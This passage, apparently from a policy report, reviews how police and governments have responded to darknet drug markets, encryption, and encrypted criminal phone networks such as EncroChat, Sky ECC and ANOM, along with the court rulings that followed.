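Trade would shrink only if many buyers stopped trusting every market, or if so many sellers left that the rest couldn't meet demand. But publicity can increase trade. Van Wegberg and Verburgh cite the sociologist Isak Ladegaard, who linked media coverage of the Silk Road closures to higher sales, perhaps because potential customers learned from the news that such markets existed.

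ElBahrawy and colleagues found that total trade began to fall at the end of 2018. This could be a delayed effect of lost trust, but the decline started more than a year after Operation Bayonet, and part of it may only reflect traders switching to Monero.

### How large the trade is now

Darknet markets and drug sellers received nearly $2.6 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, a modest rise on the year before, according to Chainalysis figures republished by MEXC. That is about three times the ransom payments Chainalysis counted that year. TRM Labs, a competitor, found a steeper rise of 20%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Illicit Crypto Activity Hits Record $158bn in 2025*. UNODC, the UN drugs office, gives a figure of $2.5 billion in *Drug supply>>Dark Web*, but it cites only "one estimate", so this may not be a separate count.

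Darknet market inflows have fallen sharply only once in recent years, in 2022, when police closed Hydra. They dropped from about $3 billion to about $2 billion, and MEXC reports that they have risen ever since. Three years later they still hadn't returned to their earlier level, so Hydra is the closure most likely to have had a lasting effect. But the whole drop can't be attributed to police, because Russia invaded Ukraine a few weeks before the seizure. Hydra also laundered money, so some of the lost inflows were never drug sales.

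Russian-language markets soon replaced Hydra. They took $1.65 billion in 2024, according to CryptoSlate's *Russian darknet dominated crypto drug trade in 2024 with $1.65 billion transactions*. Their operators often let users withdraw funds before closing a site, which preserves trust in the next one.

This may explain why Europol's account is more optimistic than the totals. Piracy Monitor's *Europol*, a summary of the agency's 2026 threat assessment, reports that general criminal markets have shrunk and that their successors no longer have time to grow large. If most of the money goes through Russian sites, European and American police could weaken the markets within their reach without much changing the worldwide total.

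### Sales through Telegram

Europol's *IOCTA 2026* (2026) describes darknet markets as more specialised and fragmented than before, and increasingly mixed with encrypted messaging. TRM Labs' *Category deep-dive* explains that sellers like chat apps such as Telegram because they can reach customers who would never install Tor and don't lose money when a market closes. The visible cryptocurrency income of shops selling stolen card details fell from $205 million to $87.5 million a year as wholesale dealing shifted to Telegram, so lower market figures don't necessarily mean less crime.

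Some Telegram markets are far larger than Silk Road was. They serve Chinese-language networks that launder money for scammers and hackers, and a middleman holds deposits much as a darknet market holds payments in escrow. Chainalysis estimates that these networks handled $16.1 billion in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026). This total isn't directly comparable with drug sales, because the laundered money comes from earlier crimes.

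Unlike Tor, a chat app gives the authorities a company with a known owner to act against. French police arrested Telegram's founder, Pavel Durov, in August 2024, and a month later the company said it would give suspects' phone numbers and IP addresses to authorities who made valid legal requests. In May 2025, Telegram banned the channels of Huione Guarantee, the largest of the Chinese-language markets. Much of the business moved to a rival, Tudou Guarantee, also on Telegram, where banned users can open new channels as easily as the company can close them.

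### Arresting users after a market closes

Police now use the records of closed markets to find the people who traded there. In Operation TorNado, which ran from May 2025 to October 2026, police in 14 countries arrested 354 sellers and buyers. Their main targets had used five markets that were already offline, including Archetyp (Zorz, 2026, *354 dark web vendors and buyers arrested in Operation TorNado*). Investigators seized more than 5.7 tonnes of drugs, and the FBI said its agents had traced two suspected overdose deaths in Ohio to a seller in North Carolina (King, 2026, *Map shows global dark web crackdown as FBI announces arrests*).

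Earlier operations of this kind led to 179 arrests in 2020 (Riehle, 2020, *Blow against Dark Web*) and 150 in 2021 (Eurojust). Police arrested another 288 people in 2023 (Notes de Seguretat, *270 arrested in a global operation against the dark web*) and 270 in 2025. The five operations led to 1,241 arrests in six years. Archetyp alone had more than twice that many sellers, so an ordinary seller still has a good chance of escaping arrest.

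The number of sites closed can be even less informative. An operation led by German police in March 2026 shut more than 373,000 dark-web sites, according to Digital Watch's *Europol-backed operation shuts down thousands of dark web fraud sites*. These sites were linked to fraud and advertisements for child abuse material, and closing them did not affect the drug markets.

### An experiment with lost deliveries

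If closing a market mostly moves its users, police could instead leave it open and make it work badly. In *How to Disrupt a Market*, Gallo, Heath and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of doing this with 392 online volunteers, who traded imaginary goods for 20 rounds in groups of three sellers and four buyers. Sellers could lie about quality or send nothing, and buyers rated them afterwards.

In some groups, each purchase had a 20% chance of never arriving, and the buyer couldn't tell whether the seller had cheated. In others, each rating had a 20% chance of being replaced by a random one. A third set of groups faced both problems, and a fourth faced neither.

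Lost deliveries reduced the market's efficiency (the share of possible gains from trade that buyers and sellers achieved) by 70% and sellers' earnings by 63%. False ratings had no effect, perhaps because buyers relied on their own experience and went back to sellers who had treated them well.

The fall in efficiency overstates what police could hope to achieve, because it measures traders' gains, and for drugs the quantity that arrives matters more. The number of goods sold fell by only 18%. If a fifth of those also failed to arrive, and sellers were as honest as before, buyers received about a third fewer goods (0.82 × 0.8 ≈ 0.66).

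Lost deliveries also helped the largest seller, whose share rose from 41% to 59%. A seller with one sale in a round had a 20% chance of losing it and getting a bad rating, while a seller with two sales had a 4% chance of losing both. Police might find one dominant seller easier to investigate, but they might also have created a more powerful criminal.

The experiment did not include closing a site, so it can't show that spoiling deliveries works better than a closure. Gallo and colleagues present the method as an addition to takedowns and arrests. The buyers in the experiment had no escrow to refund them and no other market to go to. Intercepting a fifth of all drug parcels would be extremely difficult, since many are ordinary letters. The method suits stolen card numbers much better, because a bank can cancel the cards after the sale.

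### How long the response took

The lags run from 31 January 2011, when Silk Road opened. A court later described its business in detail.

| Lag to | Months | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First major police action | 32 | Closure of Silk Road, October 2013 |
| First law written for the problem | 126 | Germany's offence of running a criminal trading platform, August 2021 |
| First measured reduction in harm | 45 | Operation Onymous, November 2014 |

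Police took longer to respond to darknet markets than to botnets or ransomware, although the problem was publicly known. A news article made Silk Road famous in June 2011, and two US senators demanded its closure within days.

The long wait for a law did little harm, because American prosecutors were able to convict Ulbricht of drug trafficking, money laundering and other existing offences. The German law is more useful in cases where prosecutors would otherwise have to prove that an operator knowingly helped with particular sales.

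The third lag is the least certain, because the study of Onymous measured supply and demand on the markets rather than harm to drug users. People who can't buy online may buy from a street dealer instead, with no reviews to warn them about a bad batch. If only a lasting fall in trade counts, the lag is 134 months, until Hydra closed.

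## Encryption: attempts to restrict it by law

Governments tried to restrict encryption before criminals had made much known use of it, whereas they reacted to botnets and ransomware after crimes had happened. Almost twenty years before Silk Road opened, the US government was trying to stop the spread abroad of PGP, the program that sellers on darknet markets use to protect their customers' addresses. Governments first tried to limit encryption software itself, and later to make companies keep a way to read their customers' data.

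### PGP and the arms-export rules

Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP (Pretty Good Privacy) for free in June 1991. He hurried the release because a bill before the Senate called on communications companies to make sure they could give the government readable copies of messages. PGP gives each user a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message, and a private key, which is needed to decrypt it. No company holds the private key, so a court can seek the readable message only from the people who wrote or received it.

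Other people posted PGP on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. American law classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it without a licence was a crime. The Customs Service began a criminal investigation of Zimmermann in 1993. Programmers and civil-liberties groups helped to pay for his defence. In January 1996 prosecutors dropped the case without charging him or giving a reason. They would have struggled to prove that Zimmermann had exported anything, and a conviction would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

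The rules covered software on a disk but not the same code printed in a book. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, supporters printed the code of a newer version, took the books to Europe and scanned the pages to rebuild the program legally.

### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed Clipper, a chip that would protect phone calls with strong encryption but still let police decrypt them. The National Security Agency (NSA) had designed the chip. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could identify the chip from this block, obtain the two halves of its key and decrypt the call.

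Clipper was voluntary, and few people wanted it. Civil-liberties groups didn't trust the government with the keys. Computer companies expected foreign customers to reject phones that American agencies could tap, and cryptographers objected that the NSA had kept the encryption method secret. In a 1994 Time/CNN poll, 80% of Americans opposed the chip.

That year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way to use the encryption while preventing police from reading the messages. A receiving chip checked the block of data with a 16-bit checksum, so a random fake block passed about once in 65,536 attempts. At 38 milliseconds an attempt, finding a fake that passed took about 42 minutes on average. That was too slow for a phone call but fast enough for email or files. AT&T sold few Clipper phones, mostly to the government, and by 1996 the plan had failed.

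In 1994, Congress passed a wiretapping law that required phone companies to make their networks tappable. The law didn't require them to decrypt calls if only the customer had the key.

### Bernstein v. United States and the end of the export rules

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method called Snuffle, including its source code. The State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and argued that source code is speech and that the government can't require a licence to publish it.

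A federal judge agreed, and in May 1999 so did an appeals court, by two votes to one. The court then withdrew its opinion so that a larger panel could hear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before that panel reached a decision. *Bernstein* is therefore weaker authority than people often suppose, including for arguments against restricting the release of AI model weights. But in 2000 another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

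Commercial pressure probably mattered more than the lawsuit. For much of the 1990s, American companies could freely export mass-market software only if its keys were no longer than 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values (2^40), few enough that in 1995 Damien Doligez, a French researcher, broke one from Netscape's web browser in eight days, mostly with idle computers. In 1997 a Berkeley student broke another in three and a half hours. Each extra bit doubles the work, so a 128-bit key would take 2^88 times as long.

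American software companies were therefore selling foreign customers products that a student could break, while foreign competitors could sell better ones. The government offered to let the American companies export 56-bit keys if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover the keys. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the Commerce Department lifted most of the restrictions. Companies could export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and anyone could publish encryption source code online after notifying the government.

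France relaxed a stricter policy at about the same time, in 1999. It had required official permission to use strong encryption even within the country.

The American rules continued to cause damage after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that many websites and browsers still supported the old export-grade keys, and that attackers could trick them into using those instead of strong ones.

### The FBI's case against Apple

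In September 2014 Apple announced that it could no longer unlock iPhones running its latest software, because the encryption depended on the user's passcode. Google made a similar promise for Android. James Comey, then the FBI's director, warned that police were "going dark", meaning that they had the legal authority but not the technical means to read evidence. In 2016 WhatsApp finished introducing end-to-end encryption, which only the sender and recipient can undo, for its more than a billion users. People who had never heard of PGP now had similar protection automatically.

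The dispute reached court after a couple killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, in December 2015. The FBI had the husband's work iPhone, but the phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcode guesses. In February 2016 a judge ordered Apple to write software that would turn off this feature and the delays between guesses. The FBI could then have tried all 10,000 four-digit passcodes in about 13 minutes, at 80 milliseconds each.

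The order relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which gives courts a general power to issue orders that help them do their work. Apple refused to comply, arguing that Congress had never authorized courts to compel this kind of help, that forcing it to write code would violate its freedom of speech, and that other governments would demand the same software. Most large technology companies supported Apple, while some of the victims' families supported the FBI.

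The day before the hearing in March, the government asked for a delay, and a week later it said it had unlocked the phone without Apple. *Going dark?* (Hartel and van Wegberg, 2023) cites a report that the FBI paid a specialist company more than $1 million. No higher court decided whether the order was lawful. In 2018 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI hadn't consulted all its technical staff before going to court, and that the head of one unit had known that a contractor was close to a solution.

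Two senators drafted a bill in 2016 to make companies decrypt data on a court's order, but Congress never voted on it.

### Orders to companies in Australia and Britain

Australia's law, passed in December 2018, lets agencies ask a company for voluntary help, order it to use an ability it already has, or order it to build a new one. Technology companies and security researchers opposed the law. As a concession, it forbids orders that would create a "systemic weakness", but these critics said the definition was too vague to protect anyone. In the law's first years, almost all the uses recorded in published reports were voluntary requests, and none were orders to build something new. The law may still have influenced companies, since they are more likely to help voluntarily when agencies could order them to.

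Britain has gone further with its Investigatory Powers Act 2016, which lets the government issue technical capability notices. These are secret orders that require a company to keep or create the ability to help investigators. By early 2025 the government had served one on Apple over Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that encrypts iCloud backups with keys stored only on the user's devices. Without the feature, Apple holds the keys and can hand over data when it receives a warrant.

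Apple withdrew the feature from Britain in February 2025 instead of redesigning it. The Record quoted the company as saying it had "never built a backdoor or master key". American politicians also objected. Martin (2026) recalls in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice* that Donald Trump compared the demand to something one hears about with China. According to the anoni.net community's *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026), Britain reportedly withdrew the first notice, and a second was believed to apply only to users in Britain. Court documents described in Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* suggest that the order covered several kinds of ordinary iCloud data as well as the optional feature.

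Apple filed a second complaint in 2026, according to Liberty (2026), a civil-liberties group that has brought its own challenge with Privacy International. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears such cases, confirmed that the government had given Apple a notice. Martin reports that the judges rejected the claim that merely confirming the notice would harm national security, since adversaries would learn nothing from it that they couldn't find elsewhere. The judges haven't yet considered whether the notice is lawful, and a hearing on that should take place in the first half of 2027.

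The British government has so far got some of what it wanted. In late November 2026, new users in Britain still couldn't turn on Apple's Advanced Data Protection. Existing users will eventually have to turn it off to keep their iCloud accounts, but the anoni.net community found no deadline. Criminals who know about the order can avoid iCloud, so police will mainly gain access to the backups of people who don't think to do so.

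### The European Union's plans

The EU has two separate plans that affect encryption, one of which concerns access to evidence. In June, the European Commission (2025) promised a "technology roadmap" for 2026 to identify ways for police to read encrypted data without weakening security. The legal blog Inside Privacy noted that the Commission hadn't announced any law requiring companies to break encryption. In EDRi's *Technical experts call on Commissioner Virkkunen for a seat on the table* (2025), 39 organisations and 43 experts asked to take part in the roadmap, evidently because they doubted that police could read encrypted data without weakening security.

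The other plan is to make messaging companies scan for child sexual abuse material. The Commission proposed this in May 2022, including for end-to-end encrypted services. A company can't scan encrypted messages on its servers, so its app would have to check them on the user's phone before encrypting them. Governments took the proposal off their agenda in June 2024, apparently because they couldn't agree (Stol, Lentz and colleagues, 2025, *Legal and Ethical Issues in Digital Policing*).

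A temporary EU law lets companies scan chats voluntarily. In July 2026 the EU extended it until 2028 but left out end-to-end encrypted apps such as WhatsApp and Signal, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026). Governments' representatives were due to vote on a negotiating position for a permanent law on 2 December 2026, and nearly 600 scientists had urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning, according to Breyer's *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* (2026). Breyer, a former member of the European Parliament, campaigns against the plan.

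### Whether police are "going dark"

The best-known number in this debate, the FBI's count of devices it could not open, was wrong. To argue for new powers, the FBI said repeatedly in 2017 and early 2018 that it had been unable to open about 7,800 phones and other devices in a single year, despite having legal authority to search them. In May 2018 it admitted that it had counted many devices more than once because it drew on three separate databases. The Washington Post reported that the true figure was probably between 1,000 and 2,000, which is still a lot of devices but only about an eighth to a quarter of the FBI's number.

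Hartel and van Wegberg searched 25,366 criminal judgments that Dutch courts published from 2015 to 2020, mostly for serious crimes. They compared offenders who had used WhatsApp, offenders who had used PGP phones (expensive handsets stripped down for encrypted messaging) and offenders who had used neither. In the last group's cases, police had used at least one special technical power, such as a phone tap.

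| Group | Judgments examined | Conviction rate |
|---|---|---|
| WhatsApp | 437 | 94.8% |
| PGP phones | 439 | 93.4% |
| Neither | 469 | 91.9% |

The rates leave out 63 procedural rulings, such as extradition decisions. The differences aren't statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the true rate for PGP users could be anywhere from two percentage points below the comparison group's to five above it. So the study rules out a large effect on trials, though it didn't adjust for the different crimes in each group. More than half of the PGP cases were about drugs, while violence was the most common offence among WhatsApp users.

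Police had also read the encrypted messages in many of the PGP cases, often because they had seized or hacked the servers of the companies that sold the phones. The study puts the share of PGP investigations with such data at 83.3% in one passage and 36.7% in another. A high conviction rate in cases where police had read the messages isn't much help in judging how encryption affects convictions when they can't.

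The conviction rate also leaves out every investigation that police had to abandon. Suppose police investigate 100 suspects who use encryption and 100 who don't. They find enough evidence to take 40 of the first group and 80 of the second to court, where judges convict 95% of each. The conviction rates are identical, but 38 of the suspects who used encryption are convicted, compared with 76 of the others. Prosecutors usually drop cases they expect to lose, so most of the harm from encryption would occur before trial. Hartel and van Wegberg acknowledge this and asked the Netherlands Forensic Institute about cases that never reached court, but no public figures exist.

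The researchers did look for indirect evidence in the PGP judgments. In 61.2% of the 196 investigations, a judgment mentioned an unidentified person with a criminal role, such as a client who ordered the drugs. This share did not differ significantly between investigations with and without data from the phone companies. The researchers had no comparable figure for investigations without encryption, so we can't tell whether encryption protected those people.

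Interviews are the best evidence about the earlier stages. A chapter in the yearbook edited by Stol and colleagues draws on a survey of 177 Dutch police officers and on 27 interviews with police, prosecutors, judges and other experts, all from 2021 and 2022. A prosecutor said that lack of access leads to acquittals, but that nobody can know whether the locked data contained evidence. Requests to foreign companies could take up to two years and often produced only metadata, such as who contacted whom and when. *Same but different?*, a study of organised crime in Germany during the pandemic, reports that phone taps were still routine but were losing value as groups moved to encrypted apps.

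Police have other ways to get evidence when data is encrypted. In the Dutch survey, more than half of the officers said they often or always tried to get round the encryption, for example by looking for a badly protected key. Investigators also asked judges for permission to open Google accounts that might contain copies of WhatsApp messages. One judge refused and another agreed. Encryption also doesn't hide a phone's location. Hartel and van Wegberg describe a case in which phone-mast records showed that two suspects' PGP phones had travelled together from Eindhoven to Amsterdam.

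"Going dark" is therefore an exaggeration, but police do lose evidence to encryption. No one knows how many cases they lose as a result. The European Commission claims that 85% of investigations rely on electronic evidence (quoted by the Austrian security team CERT.at, 2025), but this figure includes evidence police can read, so it can't be used to estimate the losses.

### The case for built-in access

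Police argue that a judge can let officers search a house, a car or a parcel, however private the contents, and that end-to-end encryption breaks with this practice. They say it lets a company put evidence beyond the reach of any judge without voters' approval. After the tribunal's ruling, the British government said such decisions belong with elected governments and judges, and "not in the boardrooms of technology companies".

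Metadata can't always replace content. It may show that two men exchanged 400 files, but not whether the files were holiday photos or images of child abuse. The content may also be the only way to identify a child who is still being abused, or to learn where an attack will take place. A delay of months can make the evidence useless.

Restricting encryption by law could help police even though PGP is freely available, because most offenders are lazy about security. Few visitors to the seized booter sites, for example, had used a public proxy or Tor. If police could read ordinary apps and backups with a warrant, they would catch many people who would never install anything better. Martin reports that two officials at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued in 2018 that criminals wouldn't simply switch services if they learned that police had access.

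The usual alternative is for police to hack phones. This is expensive, so it favours large agencies and famous cases over a local force investigating a rape. It also gives governments a reason to keep software flaws secret rather than let companies fix them for everybody. Apple already has a good deal of access that it considers safe. It holds the keys to most customers' backups unless they choose otherwise, and it can install new software on a billion phones.

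### The case against it

Security researchers reply that any key police can use with a warrant would also work for a thief. Giving police access to hundreds of millions of accounts requires keys, staff and procedures that work every day in many places. Someone who steals the keys or bribes an employee could read everything, perhaps without anyone noticing. In *Keys Under Doormats* (2015), fifteen leading cryptographers and security experts argued that nobody knew how to build such a system safely at this scale.

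Hackers have already abused access built for police. In 2004 and 2005 unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions in Vodafone's Greek network to listen to about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's. In 2024 Chinese hackers reportedly broke into systems that American phone companies used to carry out court-ordered wiretaps. That December, the US government's cybersecurity agency advised senior officials to use end-to-end encrypted messaging.

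Other governments would also demand access. Hartel and van Wegberg point out that every country, including those under EU sanctions, would need it to prosecute its own citizens. A company that can read messages for a British judge can also read them for a government that imprisons journalists. It can no longer truthfully tell that government that it has no way to do so, and it may have to comply or leave the country.

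If a law weakened the encryption on mainstream services, the most dangerous criminals would be the first to leave them. They already pay high prices for special phones, and the code for strong encryption has been public since 1991. Police would gradually lose the targets they most wanted, and ordinary users would be left with a permanent security risk. Encryption also prevents crime, since a thief who steals an encrypted phone or backup gets nothing useful from it.

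The security argument has better evidence behind it, because the break-ins in Greece and the United States happened, while police have never published a reliable count of the cases they lose. The argument is strongest against access to live messages. It is weaker against the narrower demand that Apple keep the access to backups that it has had for years as part of its normal service. But even that demand denies customers a protection that works, and Britain hasn't said publicly how many investigations would benefit.

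### How long the response took

In January 1995, police in Manila seized a laptop belonging to Ramzi Yousef, who had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. Investigators managed to read encrypted files on it about a plot to blow up American airliners over the Pacific.

| Lag to | Months | Event |
|---|---|---|
| First major police action | 52 | FBI records a suspect's PGP password, May 1999 |
| First law written for the problem | 66 | Britain's power to demand keys, July 2000 |
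| First measured reduction in harm | none | No measured reduction |

In 1999, the FBI suspected Nicodemo Scarfo Jr. of running illegal gambling and loans for the mafia. Agents had copied a file from his computer but couldn't open it because it was encrypted with PGP. They went back with a warrant and installed a device that recorded his typing, which let them read the file without weakening PGP for other users. A judge later ruled the evidence admissible.

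The British law also targets the suspect. It lets the authorities order someone to decrypt data or hand over the key, and refusing is a crime. But it didn't come into force until October 2007, 153 months after the starting date. A suspect facing a long sentence for a more serious crime may also prefer the shorter sentence for refusing.

Laws that make companies provide access took much longer. Britain's came after 262 months and Australia's after 287. The United States still has no such law for encrypted messages or phones. Its export controls and the Clipper chip, neither of which lasted, both predate Yousef's laptop, so the lag is negative if those count as the response.

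## Encrypted phone networks: police infiltration and the court cases that followed

While governments argued with Apple about access, police in Europe and the United States were reading many criminals' encrypted messages. They hacked companies that sold encrypted phones to criminals, and the FBI secretly ran one such network. The operations led to thousands of arrests, but courts still disagree about whether using the evidence is fair to defendants.

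### Why criminals bought special phones

Police can tap an ordinary call with the phone company's help and search an ordinary phone after an arrest. EncroChat sold modified Android phones that protected users against both. The phones encrypted messages end to end and deleted them after seven days by default. The owner could erase everything by entering a special PIN, or start the phone in a mode that looked like normal Android. British prosecutors put the price at £2,400 to £3,000 a year, in a case quoted in *The Case of Encrochat* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2024).

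EncroChat phones could exchange messages only with each other. A drug wholesaler who bought one needed suppliers and customers to buy one too, so offenders gathered on the few networks their partners already used. Users also trusted the phones too much. Motherboard, a technology news site, obtained documents showing that they openly discussed prices, quantities and customers' names.

*Going dark?*, the study of Dutch conviction rates, notes that police had already obtained messages from other sellers, including Ennetcom, Phantom Secure and IronChat. The EncroChat operation was much larger.

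### How French police got into EncroChat

EncroChat sold the phones, provided the messaging app and ran the servers that updated both. *A Real-World Law-Enforcement Hack* (Albrecht, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the company as "vertically integrated". Its app used the encryption method developed for Signal, and police don't seem to have broken it. A technical employee of Britain's National Crime Agency knew of no way to break it, according to Techdirt (2021). But the phones accepted updates from EncroChat's servers, so anyone who controlled those servers could reach every phone.

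EncroChat rented its servers in Roubaix, in northern France, from a hosting company. A French court authorised police to copy them in December 2018. Much of the copied data was encrypted, but one important password was so weak that Albrecht and colleagues later recovered it in a hundredth of a second. Users had chosen better passwords, and when police tried to crack 7,582 keys protecting users' backed-up notes, they succeeded with 981, about 13%.

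On 1 April 2020, police put malware on the update servers. The malware copied the messages, notes and passwords already on a phone, then sent police a readable copy of each new message. The encryption between users kept working.

In May some users found that they could no longer erase their phones remotely. EncroChat discovered the malware and sent out a fix, but the malware returned almost immediately. On 12 June the company told customers to switch off their phones and throw them away. The attack had lasted more than ten weeks, though the company thought it had lasted about 30 minutes.

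EncroChat had 60,000 users according to VICE's *The EncroChat Hack Was Hailed as a Major Coup Against Gangsters*, or over 66,000 according to *EncroChat*, Lassalle and Lannier's (2026) history of the French and European court cases. By June 2023 the police operation against the network had led to 6,558 arrests, and the authorities had seized or frozen nearly €900 million. That is about one arrest for every ten users, though some of those arrested may never have owned an EncroChat phone. British investigators began coming across the phones in about 2016, around four years before police could read the network's messages.

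### Sky ECC and ANOM

Many EncroChat users moved to Sky ECC, a rival with about 70,000 users. French police had been intercepting its traffic, also in Roubaix, since June 2019 but couldn't yet read it. Dutch specialists then developed a way to decrypt the messages, and from February 2021 police could read them live, according to Crimesite's *Advocaat-generaal EU-hof* (2026). Yehudi Moszkowicz, a Dutch defence lawyer, explains in Computer Weekly's *The European offensive against encrypted phone evidence* that police placed themselves between the phones and the server and used invisible notifications to get users' keys. Police ended the operation with large raids in March 2021.

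By early 2026, courts had convicted more than 1,200 people and imposed 3,684 years in prison, an average of about three years each, according to Belga's *Already more than 1,200 people convicted in Sky ECC cases*. These figures appear to cover only Belgium, because they come from a review of the Belgian investigation. Investigators had identified nearly 5,000 potential suspects. Those arrested included lawyers and an employee of the Antwerp prosecutor's office.

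The FBI ran ANOM itself, so it didn't need to hack the network. After investigators closed Phantom Secure in 2018, an informant who was developing a new phone offered it to the FBI. Criminal distributors sold the phone without knowing the FBI was involved. Each phone secretly sent a copy of every message to a server, and the FBI had the keys to decrypt them. When the operation ended in June 2021, police had collected about 27 million messages from some 12,000 phones and arrested more than 800 people.

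The server was in an EU country that asked the FBI not to name it. *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?*, a commentary on the German ANOM cases, explains that the FBI wasn't allowed to keep the server in the United States. A court in the unnamed country approved the copying in October 2019. An Austrian defence lawyer identifies the country as Lithuania in a press release, APA-OTS's *Verfassungsgerichtshof* (2026).

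### Where users went next

Criminals who fled a closed network often joined another that police were already watching. EncroChat users moved to Sky ECC, whose traffic French police were collecting. After Sky ECC closed, ANOM grew from about 3,000 active users to about 9,000 in two months. Dutch police had benefited from a similar move when AlphaBay's customers went to Hansa, but with the phone networks it happened twice and on a larger scale.

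Later networks were smaller. Matrix, which police closed in December 2024 after reading its messages, had about 8,000 users. Police had discovered it while investigating the 2021 murder of a Dutch journalist, according to SecurityWeek's *Law Enforcement Read Criminals’ Messages After Hacking Matrix Service*. Europol has described the market as increasingly fragmented, with some offenders using ordinary apps instead. No one knows how many have switched, so the small size of the later networks doesn't prove that fewer criminals encrypt their messages.

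EncroChat, Sky ECC and ANOM all had strong encryption. Police got around it because everyone on a network depended on the same company for software and servers. Users of Signal and WhatsApp also depend on a company for updates, so a similar attack on them is technically conceivable. But a judge would have to approve putting malware on the devices of hundreds of millions of people, nearly all of them innocent. Someone who runs an old copy of PGP may not depend on any shared service, so police would have to get into that person's own device, which takes far more work per suspect.

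### Drug supply and violence

The operations hurt many individual traffickers. VICE reports that Dutch police arrested about 100 people and found 19 methamphetamine laboratories within two weeks of EncroChat's warning to its customers. Across all countries, authorities had seized more than 100 tonnes of cocaine and 160 tonnes of cannabis by mid-2023.

There is little sign that drugs became scarce for long. The Global Initiative (2025), which researches organised crime, found that even the rise in seizures that followed Sky ECC's closure faded, and that wider drug markets were largely unaffected. EU countries seized a record 419 tonnes of cocaine in 2023, two years after the closure. Seizures can rise because police work better or because traffickers ship more, but a record total is hard to reconcile with a lasting shortage.

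People interviewed for *Covid-19 and child criminal exploitation in the UK* noticed no change in street prices after the EncroChat operation. One police interviewee estimated that the price of a kilogram of cocaine or heroin had risen by up to £10,000 in some regions. The pandemic was disrupting smuggling at the same time, so the operation may not explain the increase. A shortage also might not raise street prices, because dealers can dilute a drug instead of charging more.

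Police probably prevented some violence, even if the drug trade carried on as before. The NCA said it had averted more than 200 threats to life by reading EncroChat messages, and Dutch officers found a torture chamber before anyone had used it. Belgian data from Sky ECC helped to solve 15 murders and 15 attempted murders in Albania, according to Belga.

But arrests can start fights over control of a gang's business. *The Impact of Drug-Related Law Enforcement Activity on Serious Violence and Homicide* (Wadsworth, Pardal and colleagues, 2025) reviewed research from 2011 to 2024 for the British government. More studies linked drug enforcement to increases in violence than to decreases, according to Filter's *UK Govt. Publishes Report Indicating Drug Policing Boosts Violence*. The review covers all kinds of drug policing, so it isn't direct evidence about the phone operations. European countries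 lack comparable figures on drug-related violence, and nobody has measured the operations' overall effect on it.

### French secrecy about the method

French law lets a judge authorise investigators to capture data from computers in serious organised-crime cases, and the tools they use can be classified as a defence secret. EncroChat defendants argued that they couldn't challenge evidence without knowing how police had obtained it.

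In April 2022 France's Constitutional Council upheld the secrecy rules because it thought other safeguards made up for them. One required a technical official to sign a certificate vouching for the decrypted results. A year later, the Court of Cassation, France's highest criminal court, held that this requirement didn't apply to EncroChat because police had captured the messages in readable form and so hadn't decrypted anything. That reasoning fits the technical evidence, but it means EncroChat defendants couldn't insist on one of the safeguards the Council had used to justify the secrecy.

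The same court decided in January 2025 that the operation wasn't mass surveillance, because it affected only EncroChat users. Lassalle and Lannier think that the court read EU privacy law too narrowly and that French courts have never fully examined whether the hack was necessary and proportionate. The court has been more helpful to defendants on other points, for instance by letting them challenge the hack without admitting that they used the phone.

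### Mutual trust between countries

Most defendants faced trial outside France. Police shared some data through joint investigation teams, and prosecutors requested data with European Investigation Orders, which EU countries use to obtain evidence from each other. Under the principle of mutual trust, a court that receives such evidence normally assumes that the other country's police obeyed the law.

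Germany's Federal Court of Justice accepted EncroChat messages as evidence in March 2022, and the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in June 2023 that Dutch judges needn't review whether the French hack was lawful. A Berlin court had doubts and referred a series of questions to the EU Court of Justice, noting that French police had collected data without suspecting any particular user and that under German law only a judge could have authorised such a hack.

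That court largely sided with the prosecutors on 30 April 2024. It held that a prosecutor could request the data without a judge's approval, because France already had it and a German prosecutor could transfer similar data between two domestic cases without that approval. The German authorities also didn't need grounds to suspect each user. But the court said that a country that hacks phones elsewhere in the EU must notify the countries where the phones are. It also said that judges must disregard evidence that the defendant can't comment on effectively if it is likely to weigh heavily in the verdict.

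Germany's courts went further in the ANOM cases. In January 2025 the Federal Court of Justice accepted the messages even though it didn't know which country had hosted the server or what the court there had ordered. The Federal Constitutional Court agreed in September. Both courts presumed that foreign authorities had acted lawfully unless there was evidence to the contrary. *What Remains of the ordre public in Transnational Surveillance?* objects that defendants can hardly find such evidence while the order is secret, which is a serious weakness in the courts' reasoning.

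Britain had a different legal problem, because its law generally bars prosecutors from using communications that police intercept in transmission. In February 2021 the Court of Appeal held that the malware had taken EncroChat messages from storage on the phones, so prosecutors could use them. Schofield (2023) warned in *EncroChat* that if courts reversed this ruling, appeals could follow on the scale of the Post Office scandal, in which courts wrongly convicted hundreds of people because of faulty accounting software.

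### The fair-trial argument

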